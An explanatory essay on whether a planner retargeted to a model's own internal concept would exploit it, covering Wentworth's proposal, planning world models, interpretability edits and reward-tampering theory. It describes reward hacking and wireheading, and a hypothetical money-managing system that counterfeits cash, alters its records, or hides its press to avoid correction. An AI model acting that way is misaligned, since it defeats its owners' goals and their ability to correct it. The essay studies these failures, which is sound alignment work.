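# Whether a Model's Own Planner Would Exploit Its Internal Concepts

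## What it means to point a model's planner at one of its own concepts

Retargeting is a proposed way of controlling what a trained AI system aims at. Engineers train such a system by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until its outputs do well on some task, and nobody writes down the goal that results. If the trained system contains a planner and an internal representation of what people want from it, an engineer could in principle make that representation the planner's goal. The proposal assumes that the representation still matches what people want when the planner searches hard for plans that score well on it, and alignment researchers disagree about whether it would.

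### A robot, a block and a score

Suppose a robot must push a block to a marked spot on a table. Its camera images hold far more detail than the task needs, so a neural network, the encoder, compresses each image into a short list of numbers called the *latent state*. Ideally, this list keeps the positions of the arm and the block and leaves out the flicker of the lights. The *world model* is learned, and it predicts the next latent state from the current one and a possible movement of the arm. By feeding each prediction back in, the system can predict the result of a long sequence of movements without moving the arm. The *planner*, also called the search, compares candidate sequences, or plans, and picks one.

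The planner needs a score to compare plans. Suppose some pattern in the latent state normally becomes active when the block lies on the spot. This pattern is a *concept*, a learned internal representation that normally becomes active when a certain kind of thing is present. Its *referent* is the thing in the world it should pick out, here the block actually lying on the spot. *Retargeting* means setting the planner's goal directly to a concept an engineer has chosen, so that a plan scores well when the concept responds strongly to the future the plan leads to.

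Each plan then has three measures. The *predicted score* is how well the plan does on the concept in the future that the world model predicts. The *realised score* is how well it does on the same concept when the model observes a new camera picture, taken after the arm has moved. The *true outcome* is how much of the referent the plan produced, measured independently of the model. For example, a person with a ruler might find the block eight centimetres off. If the world model predicts badly, the predicted and realised scores differ. Even if every prediction is correct, the realised score can be high while the true outcome is poor, because the concept may respond to something other than the block, such as a shadow of the same shape.

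### Wentworth's proposal

The best-known version of the idea comes from the alignment researcher John Wentworth's 2022 post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, which also gave the idea its slogan, "Just Retarget the Search". Wentworth had noticed that people would describe an elaborate alignment scheme and then add that it would work much better with good interpretability tools, which show what a network computes internally. He asked why anyone with such tools would still need the scheme.

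He makes two assumptions. One is some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that very different learning systems in the same environment end up with much the same concepts because the environment favours them. His standard example, repeated in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), is a gas in a box. The molecules collide so chaotically that after a short time only the energy, the number of particles and the volume still help a human, an alien or a superintelligence predict anything. If the hypothesis extends far enough, a capable AI will have an internal concept for something worth aiming at: human values, what the user intends, imitation of a human, or corrigibility (roughly, a disposition to let people correct it). But it may not extend that far. A commenter on the 2025 update objected that concepts such as love and humour depend on the architecture of the human mind, so they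 may be much less natural for an AI than for people.

Wentworth also assumes that training produces a general-purpose search process inside the network, one that accepts any goal from a broad range and returns a plan for it. He takes the argument for this from *Risks From Learned Optimization*, a paper on trained models that run their own optimization process. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented on the post that he expected the assumption to be false of the systems that matter.

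Given both assumptions, the procedure is short:

1. Identify the AI's internal concept for the chosen target.
2. Identify the internal search process.
3. Rewire the search process, or set its input, so that the concept becomes its goal.

Wentworth clarified in a comment under the post that the new goal should go only in the outermost call of the search. A good planner breaks a problem into subproblems and runs the same search on each. To push the block left, for example, the robot must first move its arm to the block's right side, and a retargeted planner must still be able to set that intermediate goal.

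Alignment researchers distinguish outer alignment, which is choosing an objective that would be good to pursue, from inner alignment, which is getting the trained system to pursue that objective rather than another that might have done equally well in training. For example, if the spot was always under the lamp, training might produce a robot that pushes blocks towards the light. Wentworth claims that retargeting eliminates the inner problem completely, because engineers set the internal goal themselves, and he values this more than the scheme's simplicity. He complains that other proposals only move the hard part from one black box to another, whereas retargeting removes one hard part and leaves outer alignment in plain view. His claim is strongest if "goal" means the concept itself. A planner can pursue exactly the concept that engineers gave it and still miss its referent, and then a problem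 much like inner alignment reappears between the two.

He concedes that the right concept probably does not exist ready-made in the network, so engineers would have to build the target by combining concepts in the system's internal language. He also concedes that they would probably have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while it is still half-formed, because a misaligned system might otherwise develop before they intervened. They would also need experiments to learn which targets the system's language can express. He guessed that "user intention" and "human mimicry" would be easier than "human values".

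Wentworth treats robustness as the bigger problem. He did not think the basic scheme was safe enough to try on a superintelligence, where an almost-right target could be fatal, and he wanted a target that fails gracefully. The system's concepts may also change as it learns more (an ontology shift), and the target may stop working unless the system is competent enough to translate it into the new concepts. Either assumption could also be false. In that case, he argues, many rival schemes would suffer too, and a system without a general-purpose search might not be very dangerous. The 2025 update still has retargeting as the last step of his median plan.

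### A system that plans in its own learned representation

Some working systems already plan in a learned representation, which makes parts of the proposal concrete. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) presents a small one with about 15 million parameters. In Push-T, one of its tasks, a dot on a flat surface must push a T-shaped block into a target position, which is close to the robot example.

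The encoder turns each 224-by-224-pixel camera frame into a latent state of 192 numbers. The predictor takes recent latent states and a group of five consecutive actions, and predicts the latent state that follows. Training minimises the squared distance between this prediction and the latent state the encoder computes from the next real frame. An encoder could make every prediction perfect by mapping every image to the same point, which would be useless, so a second term in the objective spreads the latent states out into a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The training data for Push-T are 20,000 recorded episodes without rewards or task descriptions.

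The system learned a usable representation of the block from prediction and the spreading term together, without any labels for the block's position. Maes and colleagues tested this with probes, small models trained to read a physical quantity off the latent state. A linear probe's readings had a correlation of 0.986 with the block's true location and 0.902 with its true angle; a nonlinear probe reached 0.999 and 0.990. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts this kind of result, though the position of a block is very different from "what the user intends". The probes also show only that the latent state contains this information for frames like those in the data.

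To set a task, the user supplies a picture of the desired end state. The encoder turns it into a latent state *z*<sub>goal</sub>, and the cost of a plan is the squared distance between that point and the latent state *ẑ*<sub>end</sub> that the predictor gives for the end of the plan:

cost = ‖*ẑ*<sub>end</sub> − *z*<sub>goal</sub>‖²

A low cost is a high predicted score. The planner looks for a low cost with the cross-entropy method, a standard technique that improves a random guess in rounds:

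1. Draw 300 candidate plans from a Gaussian distribution over action sequences. Each plan covers five steps of the predictor, which is 25 actions.
2. Run every candidate through the predictor and compute its cost.
3. Keep the 30 candidates with the lowest cost.
4. Reset the mean and variance of the distribution to those of the 30, and draw again.

The planner repeats this for up to 30 rounds on Push-T and 10 on the other tasks. A single planning call can score 9,000 candidates using only the model's predictions. The mean of the last distribution is the plan. The system executes the 25 actions, takes a new image and plans again. The network's weights stay fixed throughout, so even a surprising image changes only the starting point of the next search.

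Planning of this kind usually works. When Zeng, Ren and colleagues reran the system for *PhyLatent* (2026), it solved 84.5% of Push-T problems and 69.7% of problems in which a robot arm moves a cube.

LeWorldModel's setup resembles retargeting in that the goal is a point in the model's learned representation, the planner accepts any such point, and changing the task doesn't require retraining the network. But people wrote the planner, and it sits outside the trained network, so nobody has to find a search process inside the network. The goal differs too. An encoded image is one complete scene, and because the latent state also records where the dot is, a plan that puts the block in exactly the right place can score worse for leaving the dot somewhere else. A concept such as "block on the spot" would cover every scene in which the block is there, and "diamond" would cover every diamond. LeWorldModel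 can therefore show what happens when a hard search runs against a learned representation, but not whether a large network contains a planner or a concept of user intent.

### What counts as exploitation

A planner that ranks 9,000 candidates by score may choose a plan because an error in the concept or the world model gave it a high score, even though its true outcome is poor. This is called *exploitation*. A *hole* is a bad plan or state that the model scores as good. For the robot, a hole might be a fast jab of the arm, unlike anything in the training data, for which the predictor wrongly shows the block ending up on the spot. If a plan fails because the arm slips on a patch of oil, that is not exploitation, because an error in the concept or the world model did not put the plan at the top of the ranking.

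One can see this happen by interrupting the search. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran the cross-entropy planner on released world models and executed its current plan in a simulator after every round. With DINO-WM, a world model that uses a pretrained image encoder, they set the task of steering through a door in a wall. The plan succeeded on 56% of problems after 11 rounds and on 39% after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. On many problems, then, the search had held a working plan and given it up for a failing one. In all 61 cases where Tian and colleagues could compare the two, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost. (They report a "true cost" as well, which is the planner's own objective computed on the frame that the simulator reaches, and so a realised score in the terms above. Success in the simulator is the true outcome.)

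The size of the effect varies a lot. On the wall task, the failing plans exploited a known defect in the training data, where position labels disagreed with the images. With LeWorldModel on Push-T, the final plan failed on 15 (about 8%) of the 178 problems that at least one round had solved.

This general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives the standard wording as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* defines a Goodhart effect more exactly, as one that occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. The optimizer's curse, the tendency of the best-scoring option among many to be overrated, is closely related. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth points out that if a score is within ε of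 the true value for every possible plan, the top-scoring plan is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because its score may be ε too high and the best plan's score ε too low. But the damage comes when the score stops tracking the goal altogether in some region, as when a Soviet factory with a quota for the number of nails made useless tacks. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that this distinction is hard to use in practice, because without a mathematical description of the gaps between an objective and what its designers meant, nobody can tell the harmless gaps from those that collapse under strong optimization.

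### The question and two answers

Would a planner whose goal is one of the system's own concepts exploit that concept when it searches hard?

Some researchers expect that a planner mostly would not exploit the model's own concepts, because learning to predict the world shapes those concepts. The system needs a concept of the block that tracks blocks, since a concept that tracked something else would keep producing wrong predictions. Those errors would lead to *prediction-error feedback*, the correction of the world model by the difference between what it predicted and what it then observed. If the planner considers holding a photograph of the finished task in front of the camera, a good world model predicts a photograph in front of the camera and a block that has not moved. The concept gives that predicted future a low score, so the planner rejects the plan. On this view, exploitation comes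 from *grader optimization*, an avoidable design in which the main or only aim of decision-making is a high output from an evaluator. A robot that thinks of a few ways to move the block and takes the most promising one also uses an evaluator, but it does not search for inputs that would fool the evaluator.

Other researchers expect exploitation because planning leads to states on which the concept was never tested. Training tests a concept only on the states that occur in training, and a useful planner will propose actions that nobody has tried, which lead outside that range. The concept will wrongly score some of those states highly, and a search that ranks plans by score will move towards them even if no part of the system aims to fool another. Better prediction does not help when the concept is wrong. Suppose a system's diamond concept also responds to another crystal that is easier to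 make. The world model may predict the crystal perfectly, and the planner will still fill the warehouse with it. Feedback comes only after the plan has run, and because the observation matches the prediction, there is no prediction error to correct the concept.

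## Finding the planner and the concept inside a trained network

The planner and its goal are easy to identify in LeWorldModel, but Wentworth's proposal concerns networks that develop a planner during training. In such a network, an engineer must find the planner, the place where it receives its goal, and the concept to insert there.

The planner is hard to find because nobody knows what it would look like. *Searching for Search* points out that people can name clear examples of search algorithms but have very little idea which algorithms neural networks learn, and that the possibilities extend far beyond the familiar examples. Researchers therefore test for what a planner does. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts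 on the result. Retargeting also requires a separate place where the system's goal comes in, and a system can pass this test without having one.

### Whether a learned search would accept a new goal

Rohin Shah expressed doubt in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He thought that general-purpose search was a very specific guess about how intelligence works, supported only by weak arguments, and that search is inefficient compared with heuristics, the rules of thumb that reduce the computation a problem takes. A model that can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations can't compare 10<sup>100</sup> plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, and take the best, but then most of the work is in producing those candidates. If they all suit the old goal, using a new goal to choose among them changes little.

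Wentworth objected that Shah seemed to be picturing search as guess-and-check. A\*, a standard route-finding algorithm, extends partial routes instead of listing complete ones, and it uses a heuristic, such as an estimate of the remaining distance, to decide which to extend next. Shah answered that A\* illustrates his worry, because retargeting it requires changing both the goal and the heuristic, and the heuristic is very specific to its setting and goal. Even an engineer who knew exactly what the goal should be wouldn't know how to write the heuristic.

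Wentworth replied that a system can generate heuristics automatically by relaxing constraints. It drops some of them, solves the easier problem and uses that solution as a guide. In a maze without the walls, the shortest route is a straight line, and its length is a usable estimate for any start and end. The heuristic depends on the environment and hardly at all on the goal. For the robot at the table, one could ignore the arm and suppose that the block slides straight to the spot, and the same method would work for any other spot. Wentworth expects a trained general-purpose search to contain methods for generating heuristics, plus some fixed heuristics about its environment.

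Shah then distinguished two designs. In one, the system formulates subgoals, turns each into a search problem and passes it to a search subroutine. In the other, the whole system is a single search with one goal fixed in its weights. He asked why gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in training, would not fill that search with heuristics specific to its only goal. Wentworth said he meant roughly the design with a subroutine. But in that design another part of the system already sets the subroutine's goals from moment to moment, and Shah asked whether the engineer was supposed to disconnect that part. He added that if a fixed goal worked well, training would presumably have fixed one already, namely reward.

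Wentworth answered that only the goal of the outermost call would change. He expects a search that accepts many goals partly because the inner calls work on subproblems. Shah agreed that a trained system could plausibly have this structure and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail on it, although he could not tell where the concepts would be. He still expected real systems to be tuned to the domains they trained on and search to play a minor role.

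By the end, Shah and Wentworth disagreed about how much of a system's planning skill carries over to a goal it never had in training. If someone had complete read and edit access to an adult's brain, Shah would expect retargeting to fail, while Wentworth would expect it to work, though the resulting person would pursue the one target far more single-mindedly than people normally do.

Another commenter illustrated the point about heuristics with Stockfish, a chess engine that combines search with judgements specialised for winning. Suppose someone wants it to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has. (Taken literally, this goal is odd because no player ever has more pawns than at the start, but keeping pawns for as long as possible would also work as an example.) The engine's judgements about which moves tend to win would no longer help, and its table of solved endgames would need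 recomputing. By the same reasoning, an AI that has a concept of human values would still have to learn how its actions affect those values in the long run. Until then, it would lose to AIs with specialised heuristics. One reply was that competition might be mild enough for an AI with the right goal to succeed even if it pursued that goal clumsily. Another was that developers would gain a lot from just being able to read the search's current target, because they could restart training whenever the target was wrong.

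### Finding a plan in a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and good play requires looking ahead. Several groups have studied the same type of recurrent network on Sokoban. The network keeps a grid of numbers that matches the board and updates it several times before each move. Training rewards the network for solving puzzles, and it has no built-in planner or world model.

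Bush and colleagues looked for a plan in three steps:

1. *Probe for it.* They guessed that the network records, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. A linear probe tried to read this from the 32 numbers the network keeps for that square. It did far better than a probe that read the board itself, so the probe was not simply working out the answer from the position.
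2. *Watch it form.* The directions joined up into routes from boxes to targets. Sometimes a route turned out to be blocked, and a longer one replaced it. When the researchers held the player still for five steps, the extra computation made the decoded plan a better prediction of what the player went on to do.
3. *Change it.* They built puzzles with a short and a long solution, and added the probe's own vectors to the network's state, marking the short route as "never" and the start of the long route with a direction. An edit counted as successful if the network then solved the puzzle the long way.

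On 200 such puzzles, edits to the player's route succeeded 90–99% of the time, depending on the layer, and edits to a box's route succeeded 56–81% of the time. Random vectors of similar size succeeded 28–34% of the time for the player's route and 4–32% for a box's route. The third step is needed because the network may not use the information a probe can read from it.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that the network's plan predicts its actions about 50 steps in advance. They also found that the network walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute, and that training rewards this.

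In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then located the plan without probes. The network's state has 96 channels, each a grid over the board, and they found that 59 of these carry the plan. A high value at a square in a "right" channel means that a box or the player will move right from that square. Erasing what the 59 channels carried over from one step to the next cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Edits to the box channels changed the next move as intended in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for edits using a probe. For the channels that record the player's own path, the success rate was 53.2%, compared with 20.7% using a probe. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

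Finding the plan inside the network made it possible to read much of the planning algorithm from the weights. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, a few squares at a time. A wall produces a negative value, which travels back along the path and erases it. Where two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself optimizes for a goal, and claim to have shown conclusively that such agents exist. The network has 1.28 million parameters. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues compare it with the small version of GPT-2, a language model about a hundred times larger.

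This supports Wentworth's claim that training can produce a search nobody asked for, but gives much less support to his claim that the search would accept other goals. The network's goal enters through weights that respond to target squares, and its preference for short routes is not in any score. Training deducted 0.1 points per step, yet the path values do not record length; short routes normally win because they connect first. The researchers showed this by starting the network with two half-built routes that each lacked two squares. It chose the route of length 13 over the one of length 7. An engineer who wanted the planner to prefer long routes would have no length value to change.

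This is roughly what we would expect from Shah's question about a search with only one goal. It may be a poor guide to a system trained on thousands of different tasks. The planner did generalise to a larger board, though the task was still pushing boxes to targets. When the researchers strengthened the weights that extend paths by a factor of 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 level after training only on 10-by-10 boards.

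### Moving the cheese in a maze network

The best-known attempt at retargeting by hand is older and concerns the concept more than the planner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network of 3.5 million parameters trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to that corner. Three distances measured in the maze predict where it goes with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

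About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels responded to the position of the cheese. To check that the network used them, Mini and colleagues replaced their values with values from another maze. The most likely move at a fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place, so the channels carry a little information besides the cheese's position.

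They then set a single number in one of these channels, out of 32,768 at that stage of the network, to +5.5. The agent often walked to the corresponding place and ignored the real cheese. They measured roughly the probability per step that the agent would stay on the direct path to the target square, averaged over every open square in 13 by 13 mazes. It was 0.647 for the single edit and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese they had not found. The agent was harder to steer to places far from its usual route to the top right corner.

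The team's original post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, describes this as changing the network's goals while it runs, through what the team thinks is a "motivational API". A more modest reading fits the results just as well. The channels may record where the cheese is, and the edit may make that record false. Someone wrongly told that her keys are in the kitchen will go there, but she is still looking for her keys. Retargeting the network in Wentworth's sense would mean making it seek something other than cheese. The experiment found a concept that drives behaviour, but it did not identify a planner or the place where a planner gets its goal.

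The arrangement also doesn't seem to carry over neatly to agents with several targets. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* extended the maze work to such agents and did not find a specialised channel for each target. The network selected among targets by spatial gating, in which strong negative values mark regions of interest and rise as the agent collects items there.

### Planned rhymes in a language model

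Language models are closer to the systems Wentworth has in mind, but the evidence about them is thinner. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes a rhyming couplet. They trained a more readable stand-in for parts of the model, built from 30 million *features*, each active for a particular kind of content. The first line of one couplet ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and the model then ended that line with "rabbit".

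They then suppressed both words and added a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. This changed the probability of the final word only when they made the edit at the line break. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they tried, and could not tell whether their stand-in misses some of these features or the model doesn't always plan. They estimate that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts.

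Later work suggests that such edits are easy to repeat and that the planning behind them is shallow. *What's the plan?* (2026) steered 23 openly available models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, by adding the average difference between two sets of activations, and this altered planning in all of them. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* applies a stricter test, counting a representation as a plan only if it causes both the later word and the earlier words that prepare for it. For example, a plan to write "accountant" must also produce "an" instead of "a". Some models pass in simple cases like this. In couplets they often settle on a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead. Steering does bring out some planning, which increases with model size.

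In these experiments the researchers insert the planned word itself, which is the result of any search the model may have run. None of the edits retargets the search, which would require changing the standard by which the model chose "rabbit" over "habit". Another experiment by Lindsey and colleagues hints that this may be hard in practice. While the model was working out the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they replaced its Texas features with California features, and it answered Sacramento. Swaps needed a stronger intervention when the new features did not represent a US state. An inserted concept may have to be of the kind the receiving circuit normally gets, and nobody has shown that "what the user intends" is the kind of thing a language model's planner takes as a goal.

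### When several features match one concept

Retargeting is simplest if the network has only one representation of the thing an engineer cares about. The maze network has at least 11 channels for cheese. The Sokoban network has between three and six box channels for each direction, some for the next few moves and some for much later ones. Facts in language models can be scattered too. ROME, a method for editing single facts, can make a model describe the Eiffel Tower as standing in Rome, but the edited model does not mention the tower when the subject is Rome.

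Duplicate representations of the same concept are mostly a nuisance, since an engineer who edits only some of them gets a weaker effect. Candidates that agree throughout training but mean different things are a worse problem. For the concept "what the user intends", a language model might separately represent what the user literally asked for, what the user would approve of on seeing the result, and what a typical person in the user's position would want. All of these would be active together in ordinary conversations, so a probe trained on such conversations could detect any of them or a mixture. A planner that searches hard for plans that score well on approval may choose very different plans from one that searches for plans that fit the literal request.

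*Finding Goals in the World Model*, a 2022 proposal, shows that this problem remains even if the planner poses no difficulty. It assumes a hand-written search that would look through the learned world model for the computation that represents a particular human, and infer that person's goals from what the computation is good at achieving. One of the proposal's authors concluded that the key difficulty is identifying agents, "or even just 'computations'", in the world model. A commenter added that the AI's most accurate model of people, though best for predicting what they will do, might not be the one that fits how they want to be understood. The second model may be the better place to look for a goal.

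Activation edits can show which candidate feature drives behaviour, but that feature may still represent the wrong thing. To find out which candidate tracks what the concept refers to, researchers need situations in which the candidates disagree, such as when a user asks for one thing but plainly means another.

### Telling a weak planner from one that exploits the concept

None of these edits tests exploitation, which requires a planner to compare plans by how strongly a concept responds to the futures they lead to. In the maze, the researchers held one activation at a fixed value, so nothing the agent did could raise it, and a plan that triggered the concept falsely would have had no advantage. In Sokoban, they renewed the block on the short route at every step, but the goal was still to get boxes onto targets. In the couplet, they supplied the word at a single position. A test of exploitation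 would have to keep the concept as the goal throughout the search and give the search many plans to choose from.

Suppose someone does that with the robot, and the block still ends up in the wrong place. Shah's argument suggests one explanation, that the planner has no heuristics for its new goal and never found a good plan. Another is that the planner found a bad plan that the model scores too highly. A person can distinguish these by writing a plan that is known to work and having the same model score it. If the hand-written plan gets a predicted score of 0.9 and the planner's own choice got 0.4, the search is at fault, because the planner would have chosen the working plan if it had found it. If the planner's choice got 0.97, an error in the concept or the world model put a failing plan above a working one, which is exploitation. The failures that Tian and colleagues could check in this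 way on the wall task were all of this kind. If the hand-written plan gets only 0.2, the model fails to recognise success, and its scores would not guide the planner towards that plan.

A second check is to give the planner more time to search. If the planner lacks heuristics, both the predicted score and the true outcome should improve. With exploitation, the predicted score keeps rising while the true outcome stalls or falls. Holding the player still in Sokoban is one way to give an internal planner more time without changing its weights.

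Exploitation can also go unseen when the planner is weak, because a search that rarely finds good plans will rarely find holes in the concept either. If the Stockfish argument is right, a planner is weak just after someone retargets it. Further training on the new goal would then supply the missing heuristics, making the planner better at finding both good plans and holes. Seeing no exploitation in the first days after retargeting is therefore weak evidence about how the planner will behave after another month of training.

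## Choosing whether the goal refers to the representation or to the thing in the world

Once an engineer has found both the planner and the concept, Wentworth's last step is to make the concept the planner's goal. The engineer can write that goal in at least three ways. Most ordinary plans score the same under each version, but plans that change the system itself or exploit an error in the concept score differently.

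### One concept written as three goals

A system that manages a small company's money might have a concept that is near 1 when the company has a million dollars and near 0 when it doesn't. *C*<sub>now</sub> is the concept as it works while the system is planning, and *C*<sub>end</sub> is the concept as it will work when the plan is over, after any changes the plan makes to it. E[… | plan] is the average over the futures the world model predicts for a plan.

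The *activation goal* is to make the concept active in the system's own future state, *z*<sub>end</sub>:

maximise E[ *C*<sub>end</sub>(*z*<sub>end</sub>) | plan ]

Anything that activates the concept counts, including a change to the system's own memory.

The *current-concept goal* uses the concept as it stands now to score the world that the model predicts, *ŝ*<sub>end</sub>:

maximise E[ *C*<sub>now</sub>(*ŝ*<sub>end</sub>) | plan ]

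Later changes to the concept can't raise this score, because *C*<sub>end</sub> does not appear in it.

The *referent goal* treats the concept as evidence about something else, which the system should go on identifying. The system considers several possible meanings *m* of the concept. *V*<sub>m</sub> is how well a future does if *m* is the right meaning, and *P*(*m* | *D*) is the probability of that meaning given the evidence *D*, which includes the concept's past behaviour and what people say about it:

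maximise Σ<sub>m</sub> *P*(*m* | *D*) · E[ *V*<sub>m</sub>(*ŝ*<sub>end</sub>) | plan ]

The following numbers are invented. The system can try to earn a million dollars, which works 60% of the time. It can print convincing counterfeit notes, which works 90% of the time. Its training never included a good counterfeit, so the concept responds to these notes as strongly as to real money. It can also alter its own records of the company's balance to activate the concept, which works 99% of the time. The system assigns a 90% probability to the referent goal meaning "genuine dollars" and 10% to it meaning "anything that passes for dollars".

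| Plan | Activation goal | Current-concept goal | Referent goal | True outcome (average genuine dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earn the money | 0.60 | 0.60 | **0.60** | 600,000 |
| Counterfeit it | 0.90 | **0.90** | 0.09 | 0 |
| Alter the records | **0.99** | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |

Each goal leads to a different plan, although the world model and its predictions are the same. The model correctly predicts that the notes will come off the company's own printer, but the planner still chooses counterfeiting under the current-concept goal because the concept ignores where notes come from. The referent goal gives the right answer here partly because the system assigns only 10% probability to "anything that passes for dollars". If it assigned 70%, counterfeiting would score 0.63 and beat honest work.

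### The delusion box

The preference for altering records is a version of an older problem in the theory of rational agents. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined an agent with a *delusion box*, a device that lets it rewrite its observations before it receives them. They modelled the agent on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a rational agent that no computer could run exactly. They argue that versions seeking reward, a goal or correct predictions would all use the box, but that a version seeking knowledge would not consistently do so.

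In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) restates the argument for the reward-seeking agent. Let *p* be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let *r* be the average reward it expects without using the box, where the maximum is 1. Trying to use the box is worth at least *p*, because the box gives a reward of 1 if it exists. Leaving it alone is worth at most *rp* + (1 − *p*), even assuming full reward if there is no box. Trying to use the box therefore has the higher expected reward once *p* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*). For *r* = 0.5, the threshold is two thirds, and the agent can bring *p* arbitrarily close to 1 by exploring. Hibbard notes that these arguments fall short of complete proofs.

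A planner with the activation goal is in much the same position, with the concept's activation as its reward.

Hibbard's remedy is for the agent to infer a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and then compute utility from that model. He illustrates this with his dogs, which are out of sight but which he believes are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He judges their happiness from his mental model, and because he cares about their happiness, he avoids delusions that would make the model wrong. Watching a film changes what he sees but not what he believes about the dogs.

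He also proves the point for a toy agent. Its environment has three on-off variables that follow a regular cycle, except for a 1% chance at each step of a random flip. The agent normally sees two of the variables and scores when its action matches the third. It could set its own observations to anything, but it doesn't, because it would then lose track of the cycle and guess worse. The proof covers only this agent and depends on the random flips. In a fully predictable environment, an agent that had learned the pattern would no longer need its observations, and its utility function would give it no reason to keep them accurate. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) includes a theorem that agents have no incentive to delude themselves if their utility functions depend only on the state behind the observations, whereas an agent that maximises the reward it sees does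 best by fixing that reward at 1.

For retargeting, much therefore depends on what the concept takes as input. LeWorldModel in effect scores predicted camera images. No plan can change how it scores them, but a plan to hold up a photograph of the finished task would score very well if its predictor could predict the result. The current-concept goal rules out such tricks only when the concept's input is a description of the world that distinguishes the block from a photograph of it. In the table, altering the records scores zero because the system's model represents the company's actual balance separately from the recorded one.

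### Fixing the concept keeps its errors

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed how an agent could interfere with its own reward. A reward function converts a state of the world into a number for the agent to maximise. Write *S*<sub>t</sub> for the state at time *t* and Θ<sub>t</sub> for the settings of the reward function at that time. A standard agent maximises the sum of *R*(*S*<sub>t</sub>; Θ<sub>t</sub>), so it can gain by changing the settings. *Current-reward-function optimization*, an idea they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, replaces Θ<sub>t</sub> with Θ<sub>k</sub>, the settings at the moment *k* when the agent is choosing:

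Σ *R*(*S*<sub>t</sub>; Θ<sub>t</sub>) becomes Σ *R*(*S*<sub>t</sub>; Θ<sub>k</sub>)

The agent's later actions cannot alter Θ<sub>k</sub>, because they come after it. For the same reason, the current-concept goal removes the incentive to tamper with the concept.

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, tried this in a small grid world where the user wanted diamonds and the agent could change the reward to favour rocks, which were more plentiful. A standard agent soon learned to make the change. It collected more reward but far fewer diamonds than an agent that used the current reward function.

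The current reward function was correct in that experiment, but if it is wrong, the planner pursues its errors too. Suppose the concept's score for a future is *V* + *e*, where *V* is how much of the referent the future contains and *e* is the concept's error. The planner maximises the average of this sum, so a point of *e* counts as much as a point of *V*. The score of 0.90 for counterfeiting consists entirely of *e*. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* makes a similar point about errors in the world model, with the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

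The planner may even act to prevent the error from being corrected. Everitt and colleagues describe a grid in which the reward function wrongly favours rocks until the agent walks past the user, who corrects it. One type of agent foresees that a corrected reward function would make it stop gathering rocks, so it avoids the user and keeps gathering them. Another type plans as if its present reward function would govern all its future actions. It has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets the correction and gathers diamonds. The money-managing system could be either type. If it foresees that the owner would correct its concept after finding the printing press, it has a reason to hide the press. These results describe ideal agents and depend on several assumptions, such as that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions.

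Wentworth's worry that a target may stop working as the system learns also applies here. Everitt and colleagues imagine a model that is 90% confident that the world is in state 1 and 10% that it is in state 2. It might store this belief as (0.9, 0.1) today and (0.1, 0.9) after more training. A reward function that still reads the first number would then favour the opposite behaviour. A planner that foresees the mismatch may have a reason to stop the model from learning.

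Everitt and colleagues conclude that a reward based on the agent's beliefs prevents tampering with the reward function's inputs only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly. Otherwise the agent may seek out belief states that the reward function misinterprets, which, for a retargeted planner, means exploiting the concept.

### The pointers problem

Wentworth had already discussed in *The Pointers Problem* why it is hard to aim at the thing itself. People value things that they infer rather than see directly, such as trees or the happiness of strangers. They want strangers to be happy, which is different from wanting to believe it. Suppose an AI learns someone's preferences by having her rank pictures of possible worlds. A genocide in a remote country will affect her ranking only if the pictures show it, perhaps in a news report. The AI may then conclude that she wants genocides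 to stay out of the news. It would have learned to satisfy her estimate of how good a world is.

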